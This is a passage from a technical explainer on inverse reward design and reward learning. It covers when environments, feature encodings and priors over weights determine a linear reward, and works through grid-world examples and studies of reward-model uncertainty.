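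In new environments, the proxy determines some choices between routes but not others. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, implies that one route is at least as good as another under all the weights in the cone exactly when the difference between their feature counts is a sum of training differences, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Suppose a new map has a route with seven dirt cells and another with one dirt cell and four grass cells. The difference is (−6, 4) for dirt and grass, twice the training difference (−3, 2), so the dirt route is better under every remaining candidate. If the choice is instead between six dirt cells and one dirt cell with two grass cells, the difference is (−5, 2), and the better route depends on the candidate. With dirt at −1, the grass route is better if grass is −2, and the dirt route is better if grass is −3. Both maps contain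 only terrain from training, so familiar features don't guarantee that the proxy determines the choice.

### Evidence from several environments

When Alice writes proxies for several maps, any weights that remain possible must lie in all of the resulting cones. In the next table, Alice is perfectly accurate and values dirt at −1 and grass at −3. The robot knows the dirt weight, and on each map it can take either an all-dirt route or a route with one dirt cell and two grass cells.

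| Length of the dirt route | Route under Alice's proxy | Grass weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | dirt | −1.5 or lower |
| 9 cells | grass | −4 to −1.5 |
| 6 cells | dirt | −4 to −2.5 |
| 8 cells | grass | −3.5 to −2.5 |

The second map gives the first lower limit because it is the first on which Alice accepts grass. The third map would have added nothing if its dirt route had been ten cells long, because the grass route would already have had the higher reward under every remaining weight.

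The likelihood compares routes only within a map. If one map had only dirt and grass and another had only gravel and lava, a perfectly chosen proxy for each would show how dirt compares with grass and gravel with lava, but not how dirt compares with lava. A third map on which routes trade dirt against gravel or lava could connect the two pairs.

In the grid-world study by Ratner and colleagues, participants used sliders to tune weights for the same five maps, both separately and jointly. None of these maps contained every terrain type. The regret figures come from 100 new maps. In the robot-arm study, 60 participants set four weights, one each for the distance from the arm's hand to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. On average across the two studies, participants rated separate design as 84.6% easier than joint design.

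The geometry alone doesn't explain this advantage. If Alice makes no mistakes, a single proxy that leads to the best behaviour on all five maps confines the weights to the same cone as five separate proxies. To test this, Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the joint proxy as though the participant had written it separately for every map. That reduced the regret, but separate proxies still did significantly better. Both conditions used the same maps, so the remaining gap probably arose because people find it easier to get the weights right for one map at a time.

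In a follow-up with 80 participants, Ratner and colleagues examined the geometry directly by measuring each map's feasible set, all the rewards that produce exactly the desired trajectory. For linear rewards, this set is essentially the cone. Participants spent longer on maps with small feasible sets because fewer slider settings worked, but the resulting rewards had lower regret in new environments. Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small. This is the pattern expected from the cones, although the study used only one set of five maps for each combination of sizes.

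Another 80 participants worked with maps that differed in how many of the five terrain types they contained. Separate design did best when each map had three or four types. With two, it did about as well as joint design, presumably because a single trade-off is easy either way. With all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem.

### Choosing informative environments

In the table above, the third and fourth maps were useful because their dirt routes had the right lengths to divide the remaining range. Amin and Singh turn this into a procedure for an experimenter who watches an agent act and can build any environment on a fixed set of states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to its partner. Each round eliminates half the states, until only the best is left. The same method finds the worst. For every other state,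 the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.25, the state is worth 0.75 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter narrows down that value by repeatedly halving the range of α, for all states at once.

The number of environments needed to recover the reward up to scale and a constant grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. A single environment can't guarantee this recovery. The result requires demonstrations that are always optimal and transitions that few real experimenters could arrange.

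Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth 0. With the best single maze and the best settings they tried, the largest error on any cell was above 5. After 25 mazes, chosen one at a time to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the error was 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random got the error down to 0.97, which the adaptive method reached after 16 mazes. The search described above, which He and Dragan use to find the next environment to show a designer, applies the same idea to proxies.

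Often nobody can choose the environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces a series of tasks on behalf of one person. The reward in each task is the sum of a known part specific to that task and an unknown part shared by all tasks. The agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. If the tasks come in an arbitrary order, no method can guarantee to identify the unknown part. The same task might come up every time, though in that case the agent would need only one correction.

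For the general case, Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes the agent can make. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and acts according to the weights at its centre. After each mistake, the demonstration shows that the true weights lie in one half of the ellipsoid, and the agent replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one containing that half. The volume shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, so the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε). For linear rewards, d is the number of features, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

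This guarantee covers new environments without requiring the agent to recover the weights, so recovery in the fourth sense can be possible, with a limited number of exceptions, even when recovery in the second sense is not. However, a person has to inspect every proposed policy and notice the bad ones, and a robot's first mistake near lava might destroy it.

### Two experts and a rank condition

If an observer knows how random an expert's behaviour is, the probabilities of the expert's actions contain more information than the best action alone. Cao and colleagues study experts who maximise their total reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, and they assume that the observer knows the size of the bonus and the complete policy. Even then, the observer can't determine a reward that can differ for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards,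 but the policy gives only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 100 free numbers, one for each state, correspond to the expert's expected future reward from that state.

A second expert with the same reward can remove this freedom if that expert discounts the future differently or acts in an environment with different enough transitions. Cao and colleagues show that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant. The known amount of randomness provides a unit of measurement, so they also recover the scale, which Amin and Singh could not.

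Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for whether two environments are different enough, including a version for linear rewards. It asks whether any change to the reward would leave both experts' policies as they are. In slightly rearranged form, such a change has to satisfy, for every action a,

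(I − γ₁T₁ₐ) x = (I − γ₂T₂ₐ) y = Fₐ z

I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors, and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. Fₐ lists the features of each state under that action. The vectors x and y have one entry per state, and z has one per feature.

The three expressions all describe the same change in reward. The change must have the form on the left to preserve the first expert's policy, the form in the middle to preserve the second expert's policy, and the form on the right to keep the reward linear. If the only solution is zero for all three vectors, the two policies determine the weights exactly. If the features can express a constant reward, constant changes are always solutions, and if they are the only solutions, the policies determine the reward up to a constant.

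Rolland and colleagues state this as a condition on the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) of a matrix. The matrix has one column for each entry of x, y and z, so it has 2|S| + d columns, where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of features. Its rank must be 2|S| + d, or 2|S| + d − 1 if the features can express a constant. The features must also be linearly independent, which rules out the two sensors that always agree.

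Their main example is a firm that decides how much to invest. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and its decisions don't affect productivity. Without features, the matrix for two experts has rank 552, below the 799 required. Adding experts can't solve this, because the firm would behave the same way with or without a bonus that depended only on productivity. When Rolland and colleagues restrict the reward to three features (output, remaining capital and investment), the rank is 803. This equals 2 × 400 + 3, so the two policies determine the three weights exactly.

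The observer may not need to recover the full reward to act optimally in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid world where wind pushes the agent, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, but four experts in different wind conditions were enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind condition.

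None of these results applies directly to a single proxy, because they assume policies that are optimal for the true reward, with a known amount of randomness. The robot instead computes its policy from the proxy Alice wrote. If it computed policies under that proxy in two environments that pass the rank test, and treated those policies as an expert's, it would recover the proxy exactly. A high rank shows that the environments differ enough to separate the weights, but not whether those weights are the true reward's or the proxy's.

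### Fewer features

In the firm example, no number of experts could rule out a bonus for productivity alone, but restricting the reward to three features excludes it by assumption. More generally, as Rolland and colleagues put it, the smaller the set of features, the easier the reward is to identify. Each feature adds an unknown weight, and the training environments have to supply another independent difference to provide evidence about it. The limit on mistakes from Amin and colleagues also grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so halving that number cuts the limit to about a quarter.

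But a smaller set of features can express fewer rewards, so it is more likely to leave out the true one. Suppose Alice's robot has a single feature for everything that isn't dirt or the target. Her lava-free maps can now narrow down that feature's weight, say to about −3, and the robot applies the same weight to lava. If it must choose between a route of twenty dirt cells and a shortcut with one dirt cell and three lava cells, it calculates a reward of −20 for the dirt route and −10 for the shortcut, so it drives into the lava. If lava is really worth −50 per cell, the shortcut's true reward is −151. No weight on the merged feature could be right for both grass and lava. Splitting the feature in two allows the robot to express the true reward again, but the lava weight then depends entirely on the prior.

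## Choosing the features

Merging lava with other unlisted terrain removed the true reward from the robot's hypothesis space. Many changes to the features have smaller effects, and a designer choosing between two encodings can often work out beforehand how much the choice matters.

### Adding a constant

The mildest change is to add the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment, as a miscalibrated sensor might. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this leaves the posterior unchanged.

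The proof starts with the robot's behaviour. Under a proxy w̃, every trajectory now earns an extra w̃ · φ₀. Because all trajectories gain the same amount, the robot still chooses each one with the same probability as before. The expected feature counts under any proxy v therefore change from μ(v) to μ(v) + φ₀, and the likelihood becomes

exp(β w · [μ(w̃) + φ₀]) / Σ_v exp(β w · [μ(v) + φ₀])

= exp(β w · φ₀) exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / (exp(β w · φ₀) Σ_v exp(β w · μ(v)))

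The factor exp(β w · φ₀) cancels, which leaves the original likelihood. The prior hasn't changed either, so every candidate keeps its posterior probability. The same argument works for the shortcut with imagined demonstrations, where the constant gains the same factor, written as exp(w · φ₀)^β.

When the robot samples proxies to estimate the constant, the result holds only if the extra term for the candidate includes both the exponential and beta. Otherwise, a shift multiplies the numerator and the sampled terms by one factor but changes the extra term by a different amount. This is another reason to read the versions that omit them as misprints.

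The proof needs every trajectory to receive the same φ₀. Adding a constant to the features of each state gives trajectories the same total only if they all have the same number of steps. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies from people, warns about tasks where episodes vary in length. In MountainCar the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and in CartPole it ends when a pole falls over. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, since a constant negative reward favors reaching the hilltop quickly and a constant positive one favors keeping the pole upright. By default, the library blocks three of its algorithms from running on such tasks.

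### Changing units and combining features

A second kind of change replaces the features φ with Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix. Changing a feature's units is the simplest case. Every old reward can still be written with the new features, because the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give each trajectory the same total as w did before:

[(Aᵀ)⁻¹w] · [Aφ(ξ)] = w · φ(ξ)

Converting the list of proxies in the same way also preserves each reward's likelihood. But a designer usually states the prior over weights, and the same prior over the new weights describes different beliefs about rewards.

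Suppose the prior allows any weight between −60 and 60, and lava is worth −50 per cell. If a feature counts lava cells, the true weight is within this range. If the feature counts lava in tens of cells instead, the true weight is −500, which is outside the range, and the largest penalty the robot can consider is 6 per cell. The robot would then cross one lava cell rather than take a detour of twenty dirt cells at −1 each, whichever candidate weight it uses. A training map without lava can't correct this, though it could partly correct the error if the designer had changed the units for grass instead.

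Combining features can have the subtler effect of correlating the rewards for different terrains. Suppose Alice replaces separate features for dirt and grass with one that counts all cells of either type and another that counts only grass. The second weight is now the reward for grass minus the reward for dirt. If the prior draws both new weights independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the rewards for dirt and grass have a correlation of 0.71, whereas the same prior on the old features made them independent. Evidence about dirt now also changes what the robot expects of grass. That may be sensible, but Alice might not realize she has assumed it. For a normal prior with equal spread in every direction, only a rotation or reflection of the features leaves the implied beliefs about rewards unchanged.

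### Terrain indicators and colours

An indicator feature is 1 on cells of one terrain type and 0 elsewhere. With one indicator per type, a linear reward can assign any reward to each listed type, because each type's weight is the reward for a cell of that type. It can't give grass in a neighbour's garden a lower reward than grass in a park. It also can't represent that the first lava cell destroys the robot and the second does no further harm, because the total is the sum of the rewards for each cell.

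Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that using red, green and blue values as features would probably leave the true reward out of the hypothesis space. The made-up example below shows when this is correct. Each colour is written as its red, green and blue values, and the last row is a terrain that appears only later.

| Terrain | Colour | True reward | Fit without a constant | Fit with a constant |
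|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grass | (0, 0.6, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava | (1, 0, 0) | −10 | 1.33 | −10 |
| Blue terrain | (0, 0, 1) | unknown | −2.83 | 15.3 |

To write a proxy, Alice might choose colour weights that give dirt, grass and the target the rewards she wants. Without a constant term, exactly one set of weights does this: 1.33 for red, −0.33 for green and −2.83 for blue. Lava, which Alice did not consider, is pure red, so it gets a reward of 1.33. This is more than the target gets, so the robot would prefer lava to the target.

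The lava value comes from an assumption Alice didn't make deliberately. Without a constant, a black cell must have a reward of zero. The three known terrains leave one quantity undetermined, and this assumption fixes it. If she adds a constant of −6.8 to every cell's reward, the weights −3.2, 11 and 22.1 give all four true rewards exactly.

When trajectories have a fixed length, the robot doesn't need the constant. Without it, those last weights give 6.9 for dirt, 6.6 for grass, 7.8 for the target and −3.2 for lava, which is each terrain's true reward plus 6.8. Amin and Singh compare rewards by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, which turns both sets of values into 0.918 for dirt, 0.891 for grass, 1 for the target and 0 for lava. The colour encoding can therefore represent a reward equivalent to the true one.

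The 2017 warning is therefore too strong for its own setting, a grid with four terrain types and a fixed number of steps. Three colour weights and a free constant give four adjustable numbers, which can fit any rewards on the four types unless the four colours lie in one plane. A prior that favours small weights may still assign a low probability to a blue weight of 22.1.

The inference can also keep the true reward among its candidates. On a map without lava and with a fixed number of steps, Alice's fitted weights and the true weights rank all routes identically, so they have the same likelihood.

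The encoding works in this example only because dirt contains a little blue. If dirt were (0.6, 0.4, 0), all four colours would lie in a plane, and the rewards for grass, the target and lava would fix dirt's reward at −4.32. Even with the original colours, the large blue weight amplifies errors. If a camera measures the blue in dirt as 0.25 instead of 0.20, dirt's reward rises by 1.1 and exceeds the target's. Real terrain also varies in colour from cell to cell, which causes similar errors even when the camera is accurate.

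If trips can end early, the constant matters again. On a map with only grass and a target, where the trip ends when the robot reaches the target, the true reward is −0.2 per grass cell, so the shortest route is best. Without the constant, the colour weights give +6.6 per grass cell, so the robot wanders for as long as it can. Alice could fix this by adding a feature that counts steps, with a weight of −6.8.

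A fifth terrain type causes a problem that no constant can fix. Once the weights match the first four terrains, the reward for blue terrain has to be

5 × dirt − grass − 1.4 × target − 1.6 × lava

which comes to 15.3. Since lava has a negative coefficient, the robot values blue terrain more the more Alice dislikes lava. If lava were worth −100, blue terrain would be worth 159.3. If the blue terrain is deep water, no reward in the hypothesis space can penalise both hazards heavily and still match the true rewards for dirt, grass and the target. The best compromise puts lava and water at about −0.27 each, barely worse than grass. A fifth indicator would remove the forced link, although the robot would then need some other source of information about water.

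### Measuring what an encoding loses

Converting indicators into colours is a linear change, but it isn't always invertible. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study what happens when a learner sees the features only after such a change. They assume that the true reward is linear in a teacher's features, with weights w* scaled to length 1, while the learner sees Aφ instead of φ. The kernel of A consists of all the changes in φ that the learner can't see. Their measure of the loss, called teaching risk, is

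ρ = max w* · v, over all v in the kernel with length at most 1

The value of ρ is 0 when the changes invisible to the learner never affect the true reward, and 1 when she sees nothing relevant to that reward. If the learner perfectly matches the teacher's feature counts as she sees them, the true rewards of the two policies differ by at most ρ times the distance between their real feature counts. For imperfect imitation, Haug and colleagues add a term to this bound that grows with the error.

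With indicators as the teacher's features and colours as the learner's, the four terrains above give a teaching risk of 0.52. The risk is not zero because the kernel contains the difference between routes that have the same total colour but different true rewards. For example, three target cells have the same total colour, (3, 3, 0), as five grass cells and three lava cells, but their true rewards are 3 and −31. Routes of equal length cannot be confused in this way, so adding a feature that counts steps lowers the teaching risk to 0.

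Counting steps no longer helps once blue terrain is included. A route of 25 dirt cells has the same length and total colour as a route of five grass, seven target, eight lava and five blue cells, so every linear reward on colours and steps gives both routes the same total. But if blue terrain is worth −10, the dirt route earns 2.5 and the other earns −124. The teaching risk is 0.32.

Better evidence can't make up for such a loss. In one of Haug and colleagues' examples, a corridor has five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether she is in the middle cell. The teacher's best policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as doing so at the left-hand end. The teacher can improve the worst outcome by demonstrating a poorer policy that stays near the middle, so that the learner does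 less badly if she follows its mirror image. However accurately the teacher demonstrated the best policy, the learner would need another feature to tell the two ends apart.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above 0, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite grid, the set has corners, so the teacher's best policy may still be optimal under some reward the learner can express. They also show that when the teaching risk is small, the teacher's best policy is nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express.

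Alice can't calculate the teaching risk without the true weights, which the robot is trying to infer. But the kernel depends only on the encoding, so she can list in advance which things the robot will confuse and judge whether they matter.

### Non-linear features

A non-linear change to a feature generally changes which rewards the hypothesis space contains. Suppose a robot has to keep away from a vase. If its feature is the distance to the vase, a positive weight makes moving from five metres to ten as valuable as moving from zero to five. If the feature is instead 1 within half a metre of the vase and 0 beyond, a negative weight penalises the robot for being that close, but no weight can make it prefer ten metres to five. A reward that is linear in distance can't reproduce this penalty, whatever the weight.

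A terrain classifier is also non-linear, since it assigns one of a few labels to every colour. It would put Alice's blue terrain in a known category and give it that category's reward. A linear reward on colours would instead extrapolate, giving the blue terrain a reward of 15.3. The two encodings can give the same rewards for all the terrain in training and still give very different rewards for terrain that neither was designed for.

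Researchers who put a non-linearity into a feature also have to choose its shape. In the investment example described earlier, Rolland and colleagues use the firm's output, a curved function of its capital, as a feature. They fix the curvature parameter at 0.55, and the true weights on output, remaining capital and investment are 1, 1 and −1. The proof of exact recovery applies to these three weights and doesn't show that the curvature could be recovered from the firm's behaviour. With the wrong curvature, the true reward would generally no longer be a weighted sum of the three features.

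In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out that a robot's features limit which rewards it can learn, whether it combines the features in a weighted sum or with a neural network. If two situations have the same feature values, any function of those features gives them the same reward. A robot arm whose features omit the distance between a cup and a laptop can't learn to keep them apart.

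At the other extreme, each combination of state, action and next state could have its own indicator feature. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this encoding, which makes every deterministic reward in a discrete environment linear. A grid of 100 cells with four moves that always succeed needs 400 weights, and learning that one grass cell is bad provides no information about other grass cells.

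Bobu and colleagues try to get useful features without a designer writing formulas for them. A person moves the robot arm from a position where a feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a safe distance away. The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the way, so a path of 20 recorded positions provides 190 comparisons between pairs without the person having to assign a number to any position. The robot fits a neural network to these comparisons and only afterwards learns how much weight the person puts on the feature. In most of their experiments, the resulting rewards generalised better than those of a network that learned features and reward together from raw states, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

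### Linear rewards on learned features

Many neural networks that predict rewards end with a weighted sum, so the layers before that sum can serve as a feature encoding. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests training a network to predict rewards and using the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use this structure to infer a posterior over rewards for Atari games. They first train a network on demonstrations, then freeze everything except its last layer. Their evidence is a set of rankings of the demonstrations, and candidate weights have a high likelihood if they give the preferred demonstrations higher total rewards. Since the features no longer change, the program can sum them once per demonstration and evaluate each new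 candidate with a few dot products. It draws 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

Inverse reward design can't be this fast in general, because the robot has to plan with each proxy. The speed also comes from modeling uncertainty only about the last layer's weights and assuming that the frozen features are right. If the learned features omit something relevant, no number of samples from the posterior will reveal it.

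Several methods for language models use the same features for everyone and learn separate weights for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns the features from many raters' choices between pairs of responses, without asking the raters to name their criteria. *FaST* (2025) scores each feature with its own frozen reward model and learns only the weights, using a person's answers to a questionnaire. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accepts features that people wrote by hand, that a robot learned or that a language model proposed from a description of the task, but it assumes that a set of candidate features is available. All these methods keep the linear form, and much of the difficulty remains in obtaining the features.

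Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, test how much the source of the features matters. One of the methods they compare is a Bayesian linear head, which places a single layer of weights θ on a language model's embedding z, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and a response. The prior on θ is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction. People's choices between pairs of responses provide the evidence, and a normal distribution approximates the posterior. Its inverse covariance is

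H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response. (The full formula gives more weight to close choices, but Yang and colleagues omit these weights to save computation.) As with routes on Alice's map, the evidence comes only from differences between features. In any direction where no pair of responses differs, the variance remains at 1/λ, exactly as in the prior.

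They compare this head with three other ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on the same frozen embedding
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which modify the language model itself
- repeated predictions from a fine-tuned model with parts of its final embedding randomly switched off

The training data came from three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. The language models were either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and switching-off methods need more computation, so they used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

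Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on RewardBench, a standard test set, using a score between −1 and 1 that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. A model that gets 80 of 100 choices right, and is confident in 40 of those and in 5 of its 20 mistakes, scores 0.34. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on the smallest of the three datasets. The two methods that freeze the language model did worse than the two that change it when they used general-purpose embeddings, but they improved considerably with embeddings already tuned for rewards.

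Calibration varied less. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies generally stayed below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the confidence bounds stayed below 0.04, although the bounds error rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model. According to the *RewardUQ* project page, the main finding is that the base model's initialisation is important.

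The embeddings had already been fine-tuned on about 400 times as many comparisons as the smallest dataset contains. Much of what the linear head appears to learn about people's preferences could therefore already be in its features, and the posterior includes no uncertainty about those features. Yang and colleagues also measured only the quality of the predictions and didn't train a language model on the resulting rewards, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would prevent bad behaviour.

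The zero point of the embedding can also affect whether a comparison counts as confident. Suppose the head has one weight, with a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and two responses have embeddings of 10.1 and 10. Their mean rewards are 20.2 and 20. Yang and colleagues give each response its own interval, extending half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, so the intervals are about 15.2 to 25.3 and 15 to 25. These overlap almost entirely, so the comparison counts as unconfident. Subtracting 10 from every embedding leaves the posterior unchanged, but the intervals shrink to 0.15 to 0.25 and a single point at 0, so the comparison counts as confident. In both cases the difference between the two rewards is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an interval for the difference would avoid the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when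 a robot plans for the worst case.

### Why "linear" says little by itself

Any reward is linear in some set of features. If a designer could use the true reward as the only feature, a weight of 1 would recover it, and all the work would have gone into finding that feature. Assuming that a reward is linear therefore restricts it only once the features are fixed.

The geometry of the inference also depends on fixed features. Shi and Knox repeatedly shrink a region of possible weights by asking people to compare trajectories, and they note that the geometric tools for this make sense only for linear rewards. Each point in the region represents a particular reward only while the features stay the same. If the network that produces them continues to train, the same weights can come to represent a different reward, even though the size of the region hasn't changed.

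### Checking a proposed encoding

A designer can run several checks before relying on an encoding:

1. List every situation she can name, including ones that never occur in training, and write the features of each as a column of a matrix. If all trajectories have the same length, add a row of ones. If the rank equals the number of columns, linear rewards can give these situations any values, up to a constant. Alice's four colours pass with a rank of 4, and adding blue terrain makes the test fail, because five columns would need a rank of 5.
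2. If the rank is too low, find the kernel and turn it into pairs of routes that the encoding can't distinguish. Alice doesn't need to know her exact weights to see that 25 dirt cells are better than a route with eight lava cells.
3. Leave out a terrain whose reward she does know, fit the weights to the others and look at the prediction. If the remaining terrains force a single wrong value, the encoding or its zero point is at fault. If many values fit, more evidence or a better prior is needed.
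4. Add a constant to the features and repeat both the inference and the planning. A change in the robot's behaviour means that trajectories differ in length or that some part of the method depends on the zero point.
5. Multiply one feature by ten without adjusting the prior. Conclusions that change a lot rest mainly on the prior.
6. Disturb the features by as much as the sensors are likely to be wrong, and check whether the terrains keep their order.
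7. For learned features, repeat the inference with embeddings from a second network trained on different data. Disagreement between the two reveals uncertainty that neither posterior includes, but agreement is weaker evidence, because both networks may have missed the same thing.

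## Choosing the prior over weights

The prior limits which rewards the robot can consider, because a candidate with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever proxy Alice writes. It also determines the relative probability of candidates with the same likelihood, since their odds don't change when the robot observes the proxy.

### What the prior rules out

A prior's support is the set of rewards to which it gives a probability above zero. In the simulations of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, every weight lies between −9 and 9. If Alice's robot used these limits, a weight of −50 for lava would be outside the support, and no number of proxies could lead the robot to infer it.

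The support in those simulations is also finite, consisting of a million randomly sampled vectors of 20 weights each. A grid with only two values per weight would have 1,048,576 points, so the million samples cover the space sparsely. This does no harm in the simulations because the simulated designer's true reward comes from the same set, but a real designer's reward would almost certainly lie between the samples.

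Removing all limits can instead leave the average reward undefined. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced priors over rewards for learning from demonstrations. They suggest that someone who doesn't want to set a limit could try giving every reward the same density. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that the rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour form an unbounded set, so averages over them diverge. Likewise, on Alice's lava-free map, a flat prior on the lava weight stays flat, so −50 is no more likely than −5,000,000 and the average lava weight is undefined.

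### What the prior settles

Demonstrations can leave the weights of a linear reward undetermined along some directions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies these as the directions along which the optimal value, as a function of the weights, has no curvature. If two rewards differ only along such a direction, only the prior distinguishes them.

A uniform prior over weights favours some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli show for rewards in a box. In Alice's three-route map, for example, suppose the weights on dirt and grass are each uniform between −1 and 1. Before Alice writes anything, the probability of being the best route is 8% for route A (four dirt cells), 45% for route B (one dirt cell and two grass cells) and 46% for route C (eight dirt cells). Route A's probability is low because the cone of weights that make it best covers only a small part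 of the box.

Lazzati and Metelli replace the box with a set of rewards that makes all deterministic policies equally likely. A similar adjustment here would give each route a probability of one third. However, their set depends on the environment, so a designer who tests on two maps would need two priors about the same person's wishes. Treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption. Alice is unlikely to want a pointless detour, so a prior could reasonably give that route less than a third.

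### How units change the prior

A prior on weights sets a prior on rewards only indirectly, as the earlier example of counting lava in tens of cells showed. The numbers in the following calculations are made up for illustration.

Suppose the evidence fixes the sum of the weights on the target reading at exactly 2 for the two sensors that always agree in training. If the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the robot expects each weight to be 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the second sensor's readings are instead recorded in units that make them ten times smaller, its weight has to be ten times larger to contribute the same reward. The same prior makes large weights improbable, so the robot now expects a weight of 1.98 on the first sensor, with a standard deviation of only 0.10.

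If only the second sensor's reading in a later cell matches the target, the cell's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.02 after the change of units. The robot also becomes much more confident, although it has no new evidence. Other common priors have the same weakness. If each weight is uniform between −5 and 5, the change of units moves the first weight's mean from 1 to 2.

The same problem arises in regression. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, and its estimates are the most probable coefficients under a normal prior. The lasso penalises their absolute values, and its estimates are the most probable under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compares two ways of scaling each feature. The first subtracts the feature's mean and divides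 by its standard deviation, and the second divides by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five largest lasso coefficients under the first scaling were all zero under the second.

They also show that rare features suffer most. In their simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no noise, ridge regression multiplies the true coefficient of an unscaled feature by

n v / (n v + λ)

where n is the number of observations, v the feature's variance and λ the strength of the penalty. With n = 100 and λ = 10, a yes-or-no feature that is present half the time keeps 71% of its coefficient. One that is present 2% of the time keeps 16%. Larsson and Wallin recommend dividing such features by their standard deviation for ridge regression and by their variance for the lasso, although this makes the estimates noisier.

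Alice can't apply this remedy to lava, which never occurs in training. Its standard deviation there is zero, so the training data provide no unit for it. She has to choose a unit herself, for example by considering how much lava a trip could plausibly cross.

### How an encoding links rewards

Suppose the robot uses the colour features from the previous section, with independent standard normal priors on the weights. Lava has features (1, 0, 0) and the target has features (1, 1, 0), so the reward for lava is the red weight and the reward for the target is the sum of the red and green weights. These rewards have a correlation of 0.71. If the robot learns that the target's reward is 1, its expected reward for lava rises from 0 to 0.5, and the probability that lava's reward is positive rises from 50% to 76%.

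The colours also determine how uncertain the robot is about each terrain's reward. The standard deviation is 0.6 for dark green grass, 1.41 for the bright yellow target and zero for a black cell.

Links between rewards can be useful if the designer chooses them deliberately. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in simulated adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Situations that differ in only one respect, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards. The researchers used an Ising prior, a model from physics that links neighbouring points. It recovered the rewards significantly better than uniform or normal priors that treated each situation separately.

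### Representable but practically excluded

A prior can also effectively rule out a reward that has nonzero probability. The colour weights that reproduce all four of Alice's terrain rewards, up to a constant, are −3.2, 11 and 22.1. Their squares add up to about 620, so their density under a standard normal prior is about e⁻³¹⁰ times the peak, compared with e⁻⁵ times the peak for the weights Alice fitted without considering lava. Both sets of weights have the same likelihood on lava-free maps with a fixed number of steps, so data from those maps can't change the prior odds of about e³⁰⁵ to 1 against the true weights.

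Even if the evidence showed exactly how much better dirt and the target are than grass, the robot would expect lava to be worth 0.35 more than grass, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Lava is actually worth 9.8 less than grass, about 25 standard deviations below that estimate.

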